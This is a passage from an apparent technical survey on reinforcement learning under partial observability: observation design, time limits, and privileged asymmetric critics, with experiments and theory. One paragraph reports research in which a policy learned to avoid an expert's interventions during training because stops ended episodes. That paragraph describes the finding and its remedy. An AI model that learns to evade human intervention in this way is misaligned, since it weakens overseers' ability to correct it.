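The usual solution adds the accumulated reward to the agent's state. Vamplew and Foale point out that the agent then needs the reward signal after deployment, even when it has stopped learning. That may be expensive. Some robots learn household tasks with thermal cameras and motion sensors used only to compute the reward, and an ordinary agent doesn't need them once training ends.

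One substitute is a model that predicts the reward from the observed step. In the example it would predict the average, (2, 2), which doesn't help the agent choose. Suppose the first step also offers a safe route that ends with totals of (3, 3). An agent trained with the true rewards would still take the original route, and would average 2 if it were then given only predicted rewards. An agent trained with the predictions from the start could learn to take the safe route and earn 3. Losing the true rewards therefore lowers the best achievable average by 1, but replacing them with predictions only after training lowers the agent's average by 2.

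If adding the accumulated reward to the state raises performance from 3 to 4, the experimenter has found a missing variable, but the deployed agent can use it only if someone keeps measuring the reward. Vamplew and Foale suggest treating the accumulated reward as privileged information.

### A progress counter that made learning worse

Letting an agent observe a variable that its reward depends on does not always help. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices on Training Reinforcement Learning*, found a counterexample when they trained 110 agents to inspect a spacecraft in simulation. The agent flies another craft around the target, which has 99 points on its surface. It earns 0.1 for each newly inspected point, loses reward for using fuel and loses 1 for a collision. An episode ends when the agent has inspected every point, collides,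 strays more than 800 meters away or reaches 1,223 steps.

Position and velocity don't show which points the agent has already inspected, so the reward isn't Markov with respect to them. The researchers tested three extra inputs: the number of points inspected so far, the angle of the sun (which determines which points are lit), and the direction of the nearest cluster of uninspected points. They ran every combination of these inputs with ten seeds each. The figures are averages over the middle half of the results.

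| Inputs besides position and velocity | Points inspected | Episodes with all 99 inspected | Fuel use (m/s) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 83% | 13.6 | 8.00 |
| Count | 90.1 | 4% | 56.3 | 3.26 |
| Sun angle and direction | 98.3 | 71% | 3.2 | 9.32 |
| All three | 96.8 | 48% | 5.2 | 8.98 |

Adding the count hurt performance, both on its own and alongside the best pair. Agents with the count as their only extra input fired their thrusters at about 80% of full power, compared with 9% for agents with no extra inputs. The count-only agents' episodes lasted about 275 steps and few succeeded, so most must have ended in a collision or with the craft flying out of range.

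The count didn't help partly because it doesn't complete the state. With 90 points inspected, the other nine could be on any side of the target, and the value of a position depends on which side. The direction input shows the agent where to go next, which the count can't do. This doesn't explain why adding the count caused a drop from 83% to 4%. An agent could ignore the count, so the drop must come from learning.

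Hamilton and colleagues report that the count sped up learning during the first million steps but, in some combinations, prevented further progress by the second million. Perhaps the agents came to use it as a rough clock, changing course at particular counts. That would work at first and then be hard to unlearn. Hamilton and colleagues didn't test this. They also used the same training settings for every set of inputs, which may not have suited the count well.

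The reward also changed during training. The penalty for using fuel rose when agents inspected more than 90% of the points and fell when they inspected less than 80%. Agents with the count ended up near 91%, so they may have trained with a much lower penalty than the others, which would help explain their fuel use. A lower penalty wouldn't explain their low success rate, because it should make a full inspection easier.

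A proper matching test would give the agent 99 entries, each recording whether it has inspected a particular point. Hamilton and colleagues decided against this because it would need a larger network and wouldn't work for a target with a different number of points. Their result is therefore evidence against using the count as an input, but not against the idea that the agent lacked a record of its progress.

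### One mismatch, two repairs

The coffee agent's reward depends on information missing from its state, and a designer can fix this mismatch by changing either the state or the reward. If the state records whether the agent has coffee, the task stays the same. Rewarding every arrival at the office also makes the reward Markov, but the agent will then never fetch coffee.

Some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward unless the state includes more information. Abel and colleagues give the example of "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. No Markov reward gives all four policies that do this a higher value than every other policy. If the state also includes the previous move, the designer can reward the agent for repeating it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a Markov reward is enough for multi-objective,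 risk-sensitive and modal tasks.

When episodes have a time limit, the designer can either add a clock to what the agent observes or change the learning target. Both repairs are reasonable, but they produce different behavior. The target on the last step is normally the reward r alone. Pardo and colleagues propose using r + γv(s′) when only the time limit has stopped the episode, so that the agent learns as if the task continued. On their grid with two goals, the agent with a clock stays put when it can't reach either goal in the time left, while the agent with the changed target heads for the goal with the larger reward, however far away it is.

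The difference is clearer in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a clock and a limit of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained a little distance but left it about to fall. With the changed target and training episodes of only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps. If the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, the dive is correct, and the original agent needed a clock. If the designer wants a robot that keeps hopping, the problem was the episode ending. Adding the clock can raise the training return in both cases, so a higher return doesn't distinguish them. Running the trained robot past the limit would show whether it has learned to keep hopping.

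More information can't fix some faulty episode endings. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies a policy that an expert can stop during training. When the learner treated each stop as a true ending, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even with the reward for interventions set to zero, because ending the episode cut off all future reward and so acted as a penalty. Better information about when the expert would step in would probably have made the policy better at avoiding interventions. The remedy was to keep counting the value of the next state after a stop.

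A designer can also fix a memory failure by changing the reward instead of the observations. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained agents to find and remember an invisible path, where a wrong step sends the agent back to the start. An agent with a memory network called RetNet succeeded 16% of the time when it was rewarded only for finishing, and 75% of the time when it also received 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. In the hidden-automaton tasks described earlier, Allchin added rewards for moving to more promising states, in a form that doesn't change the best policy. On parity, a probe then identified the hidden state with accuracy 30 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common state. The margin was 28 points when the network was trained to predict the state directly, and at most 20 with the plain reward in Allchin's comparison of learning algorithms.

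If performance recovers when a variable is added to the observations, the observations and the reward were mismatched, but the recovery doesn't show which of them to change. A successful change to the reward doesn't show this either. Wolgast (2025), in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, distinguishes the fixed underlying problem from the reward, observations and episode definition used to represent it. To decide which part of the representation is at fault, the designer has to ask whether the missing variable belongs in the underlying problem. If the task is an errand to get coffee, whether the agent has the coffee clearly matters, while a time limit may exist only because short episodes make training more varied.

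## How a critic can use state the policy cannot see

The test can also keep the policy's input unchanged and give the state only to the critic, which the agent doesn't need after training. But the critic's input has to suit the policy, and a poor choice of input can make training fail even when the policy's observations are adequate.

### Three critics

In asymmetric actor-critic, training repeats these steps:

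1. The policy chooses actions from the history h, using only its ordinary observations.
2. The simulator records the state s at every step, along with the observation and the reward.
3. The critic estimates the future reward before and after each action, with the recorded state as part or all of its input.
4. The algorithm uses these estimates to adjust the policy, and adjusts the critic to make its estimates more accurate.

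Both adjustments depend on the temporal-difference (TD) error, δ, which measures how far the outcome of an action was above or below the critic's estimate. With an ordinary critic, which receives only the history, it is

δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h)

where r is the reward and a prime marks the next step. With a critic that receives only the state, it is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and with a critic that receives both, it is

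δ = r + γV(h′, s′) − V(h, s)

The policy's update is otherwise the same in all three cases. The algorithm shifts the policy's parameters along the gradient of log π(a | h), the log-probability of the chosen action, by an amount proportional to δ. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) applies asymmetric actor-critic to agents whose observations arrive late. The policy must still act on old observations, but the critic can use what the simulator has recorded since.

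### Robots that learned from images

*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz et al., 2017) brought this method to robotics. Other researchers had already given actors and critics different inputs in multi-agent tasks. Pinto and colleagues trained policies in simulation to move a dot, a two-jointed arm and a robot that picks up a block. The policy received a single camera image and an image of the goal, while the critic received the simulator's positions and velocities. The reward was 1 for being close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise.

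Because such rewards are rare, they also used hindsight replay, which stores each attempt a second time as if the goal had been a situation the robot later reached. Across five seeds, agents with a state critic clearly outperformed agents with an image critic. On a real robot arm, policies trained with hindsight replay and a state critic succeeded in all 15 trials, five each of picking up, pushing and moving a block. Policies trained with hindsight replay and an image critic failed in all 15. Policies trained with a state critic but no hindsight replay also failed in all 15, so the state critic was not enough on its own.

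In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2022) point out that each image in Pinto and colleagues' experiments gave an almost complete view of the workspace, with nothing hidden. A single image doesn't show velocity, but Pinto and colleagues had chosen actions that made it unnecessary. In the dot task, for example, the action sets the velocity directly. The experiments therefore mostly tested the effect of how the information was encoded. An image in the dot task contains 30,000 numbers and the state contains four, so a critic given the state didn't have to locate the dot. The results don't show what happens when the policy has to remember something.

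### A clue that leaves no trace in the state

One of the tasks that Baisero and Amato use, Heaven-Hell, does require memory. In a simplified version, a corridor leads from a priest to a fork three moves away. Heaven, which gives a reward of 1, is one move to one side of the fork, and hell, which gives −1, is one move to the other. Heaven is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an agent learns which by visiting the priest. The state contains only the positions of the agent and heaven, so it doesn't show whether the agent has visited the priest.

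Suppose the agent starts in the corridor and visits the priest before reaching the fork in half of its episodes. After a visit it takes the correct exit, and otherwise it always goes left. These are the values that each critic should learn for an agent at the fork:

| Visited the priest? | Heaven | V(h) | V(s) | V(h, s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Right | 0 | 0 | −1 |
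| Yes | Left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When heaven is on the right, an informed agent earns 1 and an uninformed agent earns −1. The state critic has the same input in both cases, so it learns the average, 0.

This makes the priest look worthless. Suppose an uninformed agent at the fork tries walking to the priest and back, which takes six moves and earns nothing. If we add up the TD errors along the way, discounting later ones, everything cancels except the values at the two ends:

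γ⁶V(end) − V(start)

The state is the same at the start and end of the trip to the priest. With γ = 0.99, the state critic's total for the trip is therefore (0.941 − 1)V(s), which is −0.059 when heaven is on the left and 0 when it is on the right, so on average the trip appears slightly harmful. The critic that receives both history and state gives −0.059 and 1.941 in the same two cases, for an average of 0.941, the same as the history critic. The state critic produces a large positive error when the informed agent later takes the right-hand exit, but a one-step update credits that error to the final turn and none of it to the trip.

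### Ill-defined and biased values

The state critic's values in this example depend on how often the agent visits the priest before reaching the fork, which the state doesn't specify. Baisero and Amato show that the problem is general. To calculate V(s), we need the probability of each action in state s. For a policy with memory, this is

Pr(a | s) = Σₕ Pr(h | s) π(a | h)

The sum runs over histories of every length, but a history's probability given a state depends on how many steps have passed, which s alone doesn't include. They conclude that V(s) is generally ill-defined for a policy with memory, and that the critic's target will keep shifting with the latest batch of episodes.

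An experimenter could make V(s) well-defined for each policy by choosing how to weight visits to the state, for example by counting every visit in complete episodes equally. Baisero and Amato consider giving the critic the time step as well as the state, which also makes the value well-defined. With either fix, the critic still assigns the same value to an informed agent and an uninformed one that reach the fork at the same time step.

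The remaining problem is that V(s) can be a biased substitute for V(h). The policy's update requires V(h), so a substitute should at least equal V(h) on average over the states the agent might be in. At the fork, an uninformed agent's belief is 50–50, and V(s) averages 0.5 over that belief, while V(h) is 0. Baisero and Amato prove the general result using two histories that give the same belief but lead the policy to act differently, such as turning left four times and turning right four times. The two histories can have different values, but the average of V(s) is the same for both, so that average must be wrong for at least one of them.

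V(s) can be biased even for a policy without memory. In another of their examples, the state is permanently good or bad. The good state always produces the observation "good", and the bad state produces "good" or "bad" at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it chooses the action "good", and its policy is to copy the last observation. In the good state it earns 1 per step, and in the bad state ½ on average. After a first observation of "good", the probability of the good state is ⅔, so V(s) averages

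⅔ × 1/(1 − γ) + ⅓ × 1/(2(1 − γ)) = 5/(6(1 − γ))

The true value is higher by exactly ⅙, whatever the discount factor. The agent has just observed "good", so it is certain to earn 1 on this step. V(s) doesn't depend on that observation, so it includes only ½ for this step if the state is bad, which it is with probability ⅓.

The bias disappears if the policy has no memory and each observation corresponds to exactly one state. The robot experiments roughly meet these conditions, and Baisero and Amato call such a task an MDP in disguise.

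Giving the critic both inputs removes the problem for any policy. The history determines how the agent will behave and the state determines how the environment will respond, so V(h, s) is well-defined. Averaging it over the belief gives the history value:

Σₛ b(s) V(h, s) = V(h)

At the fork, the uninformed agent's 1 and −1 average to 0, as they should. It follows that the policy gradient, the direction in which the algorithm should change the policy's parameters θ, can use values that include the state:

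∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Q(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)]

Here J is the expected return and Q is the expected return after taking action a. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extends the result to any extra signal that depends on the state. The gradient is the same on average with or without the state, so the theorem doesn't explain why the state should help. Baisero (2025) treats that as an open question in *Role of State in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*.

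The state critic's bias comes from γV(s′), which stands in for rewards the agent hasn't yet received. A method that adds up many steps of actual reward before relying on the critic should therefore be less biased. Subtracting V(s) adds no bias, because given the history, the policy's choice of action doesn't depend on the state.

### Eight tasks that require memory

Baisero and Amato compared the three critics on eight tasks using A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm. They also trained two agents that received only the last two or four observations and actions. These agents did poorly in most tasks, which suggests that the tasks require a longer memory. For each agent and task, they tried 45 combinations of settings, ran each combination 20 times, and reported the best combination.

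Besides two sizes of Heaven-Hell, the tasks were:

- Shopping (two sizes): the agent has to look up an item's position, remember it, walk there and buy the item.
- Car-Flag: a car on a line has to reach the good flag and avoid the bad one. A third flag shows which is which.
- Cleaner: a single policy controls two robots that have to cover a whole maze, each observing only the area around it.
- Memory-Four-Rooms (two sizes): the agent has to find a beacon and then leave by the exit of the same color.

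| Task | V(h) | V(s) | V(h, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell | Failed | Failed | Learned the task |
| Shopping | Learned | Slow, and settled on a worse policy | Faster or better than both |
| Car-Flag | Failed | Learned | About the same as V(s) |
| Cleaner | Learned | Learned, then collapsed | About the same as V(h) |
| Memory-Four-Rooms | Learned | Failed | About the same as V(h) |

The critic given both the history and the state did at least as well as the better of the other two on every task. In Memory-Four-Rooms, replacing the history with the complete state in the critic's input made a working agent fail. The failure came from removing the history, since adding the same state while keeping the history did no harm.

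Baisero and Amato also recorded the critics' estimates at the fork in the larger Heaven-Hell task. The state critic's estimates were necessarily identical whether or not the agent had visited the priest. The critic with both inputs learned to give higher values after a visit.

The state critic's success in Car-Flag is surprising because the task is built much like Heaven-Hell, and Baisero and Amato don't explain it. Perhaps the car passes the third flag often enough while driving back and forth that the agent can discover it without the critic's help. All of these results come from a version of A2C that uses only one step of reward before relying on the critic's estimate, which gives the state critic's bias its greatest effect.

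### Bounds on the error

The theorems show that V(h, s) is a valid replacement for V(h), but not that using it speeds up learning. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) addresses this by bounding the errors that remain after a limited amount of training.

Lambrechts and colleagues study an agent that acts on an agent state z, a summary of the history that it updates at every step by a fixed rule U(z′ | z, a, o′). The summary might be the last observation or a window of recent ones. They call it aliasing in the agent state when two histories lead to the same z but different beliefs about the environment's state.

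A variant of the tiger problem illustrates this. The agent stands at one of two labeled doors and can either enter or switch to the other door. Behind the left door is a treasure that pays 1 on every step, and behind the right door is a tiger that pays nothing. Both rooms are dark and the agent can't leave. The agent state is the last observation: left, right or dark. This is enough to act perfectly, because the labels show which door to enter.

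The observation alone is not enough for a critic that learns one step at a time. Suppose the policy always enters the room and γ = 0.9. Being at the left door is worth 9 and being at the right door is worth 0. Both rooms produce the same observation, "dark", but the left room is worth 10 and the right room is worth 0. If the agent starts equally often at each door and in each room, the critic values "dark" at 5 and both doors at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A critic that also receives the state can assign each room its own value, so it values the doors correctly at 9 and 0.

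The first bounds concern the error of the critic, measured as the root-mean-square difference between its estimates and the true values over the situations the policy encounters. Lambrechts and colleagues call a critic that receives s and z asymmetric, and one that receives only z symmetric:

asymmetric critic error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift

symmetric critic error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias

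The terms have different sources:

- ε_td comes from the limited number of updates, K. It shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many updates.
- ε_app comes from the critic's form. Even the best critic of the chosen kind may not fit the true values.
- ε_shift arises because the situations in which the critic's estimates stand in for future reward differ in frequency from those on which the algorithm updates it.
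- ε_alias comes from aliasing in the agent state.

The last of these is

ε_alias = 2/(1 − γ) · ‖E[Σₖ γᵏᵐ ‖b̂ₖₘ − bₖₘ‖]‖

where m is the number of steps of actual reward that the method adds up before it relies on the critic. The belief b uses the whole history, while b̂ uses only z. The inner bars measure the distance between these beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1. The outer bars take a root-mean-square average over starting situations. In a dark room, b̂ is 50–50 but b is certain if the agent remembers which door it used, so the distance is ½. More training doesn't reduce this term, because K doesn't appear in it.

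A further bound covers the policy. Let π* be the best policy that acts on z and πₜ the policy after t updates. Then

(1 − γ) minₜ E[J(π*) − J(πₜ)] ≤ ε_nac + 2ε_inf + C(ε_actor + 2ε_grad + 2√6 · ε̄_critic)

The bound covers only the learning gap, J(π*) − J(πₜ), and not the information gap or the policy-class gap. On the right-hand side, ε_nac falls as the number of policy updates grows, and ε_actor falls as the algorithm uses more samples per update. The term ε̄_critic is the critic's error bound given above, averaged over training. C measures how much more often the best policy visits some situation than the policies in training do.

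ε_inf is the discounted sum of the distances between b̂ and b under the best policy. It is zero with the asymmetric critic. Two aliasing terms therefore vanish when the critic receives the state: ε_inf, and the ε_alias inside the critic's error.

The remaining term, ε_grad, can instead be larger with the asymmetric critic. The algorithm fits the policy's update to the critic's estimate of each action's value. The asymmetric critic's estimates vary with the state, but the policy can't vary its behavior with information it doesn't receive, so the fit may be worse, as Lambrechts and colleagues acknowledge. All of these are upper limits on error, so removing a term lowers the limit but doesn't guarantee that the actual error falls.

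The proofs require a linear critic (a weighted sum of fixed features) and a similarly simple policy. They also require C to be finite and the rule U to stay fixed. A recurrent network breaks the last condition because training changes what it stores in memory. Lambrechts and colleagues argue that the analysis is still informative because an untrained network's memory is bound to be aliased. The asymmetric critic in these bounds receives both z and the state, so the bounds do not support using a critic that receives only the state.

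### Reusing the policy's memory

A critic that needs the history usually has its own recurrent network, which has to learn what to remember. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) show in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* that the critic can use the policy's memory z in place of the history. The policy's actions depend on the history only through z, so the state s and z together determine the probabilities of everything that follows. V(s, z) therefore equals V(h, s), and the policy gradient stays unbiased even if z has lost much of the history. This argument fails if the critic sees z without s, as in the dark rooms example.

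An experiment tested this in a simulation where one drone has ten seconds to catch another, using a camera that often loses sight of its target. The state includes both drones' positions and which of four behaviors the target is following. The experiment used two arenas, one open and one with a wall that could hide the target, and 20 seeds for each critic.

In the open arena, the state-only critic did as well as the new one. The history-and-state critic, which had its own recurrent network, scored lower, and its scores varied much more between seeds. With the wall, the new critic did only slightly better than the state-only critic. Louette and colleagues suggest that the bias matters only when agents in the same state have histories that lead them to act differently, for example because they last saw the target in different places. Their algorithm also adds up many steps of actual reward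 before relying on the critic, which may have reduced the bias further.

A fourth critic received the state, the current observation and the previous action, and agents trained with it never learned to catch the target. Louette and colleagues take this to confirm that the critic needs memory as well as the state. But the state-only critic worked well, even though it also had no memory and received strictly less information. The failure must have come from training with the extra inputs, perhaps because the critic had to process images.

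### When an agent with a state critic fails

A failed run with a critic that sees only the state, V(s), doesn't rule out hidden information as the problem, because the failure may reflect only the critic's bias. Suppose an experimenter trains a Heaven-Hell agent with a history critic and the agent fails. They replace the history with the full state, retune the settings, and the agent fails again. They might then start changing the reward, but in Baisero and Amato's experiments the same policy learned the task with the same reward once the critic received both history and state.

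The experimenter can check for this bias without training another agent by restoring the same simulator state several times, giving the policy its memory from different earlier episodes, and comparing the average returns. At the fork, with heaven on the right, a policy that remembers the priest's answer would earn 1 and one that has never met the priest would earn −1. If returns often differ with memory, V(s) is the wrong critic for the test. If they are nearly equal throughout the task, as they should be when the policy has no memory and the image shows everything, the bias is probably too small to explain the failure.

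V(h, s) or V(s, z) is the better choice for the test. A failure with either is more informative, but it still doesn't rule out the observations as the cause. The critic may have been hard to train, as the drone experiments show, and the policy still can't see the state, so no critic can make up for information missing from the policy's observations.

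## What an improvement from a privileged critic shows

When only the critic receives privileged information, the policy keeps the same inputs and network. If the agent then performs better, the original observations allowed a better policy that ordinary training had failed to find. The problem was how training estimated value or which features it learned from the history, not information the policy lacked.

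The gap identity gives the same result. Both agents have the same C*, the best return that their kind of policy can reach. If T_critic is the return after training with the privileged critic, then

T_critic − T_obs = (C* − T_obs) − (C* − T_critic)

The information gap and the policy-class gap cancel, so the improvement equals the difference between the two learning gaps. The learning gap with the privileged critic, C* − T_critic, can't be negative, so the original agent's learning gap is at least as large as the improvement.

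In the tiger problem, the recurrent agent that opens a door after one sound earns −7.5. Giving the policy the tiger's position can raise the return to 10, but giving it only to the critic can raise the return to at most 5.16, because the policy still has to listen. A rise from −7.5 to 5.16 would therefore come entirely from better learning. The agent that knows only the last sound would gain nothing from a privileged critic, because −7.5 is already the best it can do.

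The improvement must be larger than the spread between seeds, and the policy must not share any layers with the critic that receive the state. The observations may still have contributed to the failure by making value hard to estimate.

### A control problem with exact gaps

In most tasks nobody knows C*. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, studied one where it can be calculated. The agent observes a quantity v and tries to keep it near zero, while a hidden quantity z pushes it around:

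rate of change of v = z + u

rate of change of z = −z − 0.3v + noise

The agent updates its action u every 0.05 time units. The cost per unit of time is v² + u². A policy without memory has the form u = −kv, where the gain k sets how strongly the action opposes v.

| Controller | Cost |
|---|---|
| Best with the full state | 0.1989 |
| Best with the history of v and u | about 0.2004 |
| Best without memory (k = 1.65) | 0.2196 |
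| Where one-step actor-critic learning comes to rest (k = 24.8) | 0.2964 |

The best memoryless policy has a cost 10.4% higher than Gözel's reference controller, and the policy the learner settles on has a cost 35% higher than the best memoryless policy. The paper is inconsistent about what the reference controller observes. The abstract describes it as observing everything, but a later section attributes its cost to Kalman filtering, which estimates hidden quantities from past observations. Solving the problem with Gözel's settings gives a cost of 0.1989 for a controller that observes the full state and about 0.2004 for one that filters observations of v alone. The 10.4% therefore compares the best memoryless policy with the full-state controller, and that policy's cost is about 9.6% higher than the filtering controller's.

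The filter does almost as well because changes in v depend only on z and u. Two successive values of v and the action between them are enough to work out the average of z over that step. The information gap is thus about 0.0015, the policy-class gap 0.019 and the learning gap 0.077.

### Why the learner moves away from a good policy

Gözel's critic estimates future cost as a constant plus θv², where θ is the curvature. With one-step learning, its estimate settles at

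θ = 0.05(1 + k²) / (1 − βc²)

where β = 0.9975 is the discount per step and c is the correlation between successive values of v. If the control acted alone at the best memoryless gain, it would shrink v by 8% per step. Then c would be 0.918 and θ about 1.16. But z pushes v outward, on average, about as strongly as the control pulls it back. The correlation is therefore about 0.996, and θ comes out at 16.7.

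The one-step critic in effect extrapolates this slow decay of v. At that rate, about 92% of a displacement would remain after 20 steps, on average. But z dies away over roughly that time, and only about 57% remains, so the critic greatly overestimates the future cost of a large v.

Gözel gives the true curvature as 1.11, but this figure is correct only if z is unrelated to v. A large v usually comes with a z that pushes in the same direction. Allowing for this raises the true curvature to about 3, and the critic's estimate is still more than five times that.

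The critic's error then carries into the actor's updates. A higher gain requires more effort now but reduces v later, and the expected update raises the gain whenever βcθ is larger than k. At the best memoryless policy, βcθ is about 16.6 and k is about 1.6, so the gain rises until the two are equal at 24.8.

A critic that also receives z can distinguish displacements that will last from those that won't. Gözel calculates that the actor then follows the true gradient and converges to the best memoryless policy. The cost falls from 0.2964 to 0.2196 with no change to the policy's input. Giving z to the policy as well could lower it further, to 0.1989.

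These resting points describe the average update, and Gözel doesn't prove that actual training reaches them. The gain rose in all six simulated runs that started at the best memoryless gain, reaching about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps.

### A longer history and a longer horizon

The error comes from relying on the critic's estimate after a single step. Many algorithms use a setting λ between 0 and 1 to control how much actual reward they count before using the critic's estimate. At λ = 0 they count one step of reward, and at λ = 1 they count all reward up to the end of the episode. Gözel calculated the resting point for different values of λ, then trained PPO agents for ten million steps with five seeds per setting. Some agents observed only the current v, while others observed its last 32 values.

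| λ | Average horizon (time units) | Calculated cost | PPO, current v | PPO, last 32 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.2964 | – | – |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.2921 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| 0.984 | 2.7 | 0.2699 | – | – |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.2229 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |
| 0.999 | 14 | 0.2198 | – | – |

The PPO figures are medians. The longer horizon helped because the influence of z fades over about one time unit. If the algorithm counts actual costs for several time units, v has come back toward zero before the critic's estimate matters much. In Gözel's calculations, half of the excess cost disappeared once the horizon reached roughly two to three and a half times the hidden quantity's memory.

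The 32-value history covers 1.6 time units, enough to estimate z, yet it made almost no difference. No agent of either kind beat the best memoryless policy, so the agents with a history apparently didn't learn to use it. The encoding may be one reason, because information about z lies in the differences between successive values of v, and these are about a tenth as large as v near the best memoryless gain.

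An earlier implementation did reach the best memoryless cost with a history at λ = 0.9, after four million steps. Gözel hasn't found out why the two implementations differ, so the lack of benefit may be specific to one of them. Recurrent networks haven't been tested.

Gözel had first suspected that the agents failed at λ = 0.9 because their exploration died out late in training, and predicted in writing that holding the amount of exploration constant would prevent the failure. All five agents with constant exploration still failed.

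An experimenter who gave this agent's critic the full state would correctly diagnose a learning gap, but raising λ to 0.99 removes most of the excess cost without privileged information. The evidence comes from one small family of control problems. The result for the full-state critic is a calculation, and the PPO experiments didn't test such a critic.

### If only the belief matters, why does the state help?

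An agent that knows its belief doesn't need the true state to choose the best action, and giving the critic the state leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. Baisero proposes four mechanisms, which can operate together, to explain why privileged critics still help so much.

The state may contain information that the history lacks, which helps the critic estimate how good an action was in a particular episode. This should help most when the state is very uncertain given the history.

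The true state may help the critic by acting as a feature of the history. It is, in effect, a random draw from the belief, so it compactly summarizes something the critic could have worked out from past observations. This should matter most when the history nearly determines the state.

Giving the critic the state may also help the policy explore. The critic's estimate for a given history then varies with the state, which adds noise to the policy's updates and might move training off a plateau.

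The last mechanism, bootstrapping, concerns the order in which the networks learn. Useful features are easier to learn from a state than from a long history. A critic that can rely on the state early on gives the policy better updates, and the improved policy collects better data. The network can then learn the features of the history.

Baisero suggests separating the first mechanism from the others by updating the policy with a state resampled from the belief instead of the true state. For the uninformed agent at the fork in Heaven-Hell, a critic given the true state produces an estimate of 1 or −1 that always matches the outcome. Given a resampled state, the critic produces 1 or −1 at random, with the same average and spread, but its estimate is off by 2 in half of the episodes. If the agent learned equally well either way, its improvement could not come from information about the actual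 episode.

Other experiments target the remaining mechanisms:

- Adding random noise to a history critic's estimates, with the same variance that the state would introduce, tests exploration. If noise alone helps as much as the state does, the state's content is irrelevant.
- Storing a separate value for every combination of history and state removes feature learning altogether. If the benefit then disappears, the state was helping as a feature or through bootstrapping.
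- Measuring how much the critic relies on its two inputs during training tests bootstrapping, which predicts heavy reliance on the state at first and more on the history later.
- Giving the critic only part of the state shows which part matters.

The exploration mechanism also depends on the algorithm. A state-based critic adds noise compared with the exact value of the history, but a learning agent doesn't have that exact value. When the algorithm subtracts the critic's estimate from the full observed return, an accurate state-based estimate removes noise. At the fork, this difference is always 0 if the critic sees the true state, but 1 or −1 if it sees only the history and estimates 0.

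There is little evidence so far. Baisero's poster *Role of State in Partially Observable RL* presents preliminary Heaven-Hell learning curves from five seeds, comparing an ordinary critic with critics that received the full state, only heaven's position, only the agent's position, or added noise. Baisero doesn't include a run with a resampled state or conclude which mechanism is at work.

### AlphaStar's view of its opponent

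Giving the critic privileged information had a large effect in AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Like a human player, AlphaStar's policy saw only the enemy units near its own. During training, however, its critic also received the opponent's side of the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports an average win rate of 82% with this extra input and 22% without it.

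The policy received the same observations in both cases, so they were sufficient for an 82% win rate against those opponents. At least 60 percentage points of the ordinary agent's shortfall were therefore a learning gap. The researchers' improvements to the learning rule had a smaller combined effect, raising the win rate from 49% to 82%.

The comparison used a simplified setup, with one map, one pairing of factions and fixed opponents, so the effect in the full training program may have been different. It also doesn't show why the opponent's view helped. Vinyals and colleagues say they added it to reduce variance, which fits the idea that the state supplies information about the particular game. But a list of enemy units might also be easier to learn from than a long record of partial sightings.

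### Language models with an answer key for the critic

In 2026 several groups applied privileged critics to language models. Here the policy writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually receives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer. Many developers train without a critic by sampling several responses to the same question and comparing each one's reward with the group's average, which gives every token in a response the same credit. A critic can instead estimate the chance of success after each token.

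*LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) compared a group average, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic, using a four-billion-parameter model and two or three seeds per task.

| Task | Privileged input to the critic | Result for the privileged critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles, one response per question | Correct answer | Above the ordinary critic, which leveled off earlier |
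| Reasoning puzzles, eight responses | Correct answer | Slightly above the ordinary critic; both beat the group average |
| Predicting a program's inputs or outputs | Three other responses and their rewards | Above the group average, which beat the ordinary critic |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | Solved grid | Largest gain over the ordinary critic, and above the group average |

These experiments used λ = 1, so the critic's estimates served only to reduce noise in the policy's updates. Reward improved most where the extra input most improved the critic's predictions, and least where it improved them least.

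They also bear on Baisero's question. A proper Sudoku puzzle has only one solution, so an ideal critic could work out the solved grid, and resampling the grid from the belief would return the same one. The gain therefore can't come from information missing from the history. But having the solution lets the privileged critic judge a move by comparison, without solving much of the puzzle first as an ordinary critic must. The gain is much better explained by the state acting as a feature or through bootstrapping.

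In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave their critic other attempts at the same problem and the rewards those attempts received. They trained the critic on existing data, then used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 responses to mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks.

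| Benchmark | λ = 0, ordinary critic | λ = 0, privileged critic | λ = 0.99, ordinary critic | λ = 0.99, privileged critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 11.46 | 29.27 | 17.29 | 16.56 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.81 | 70.31 | 55.08 | 57.42 |
| Math 500 | 71.50 | 84.65 | 78.90 | 79.75 |
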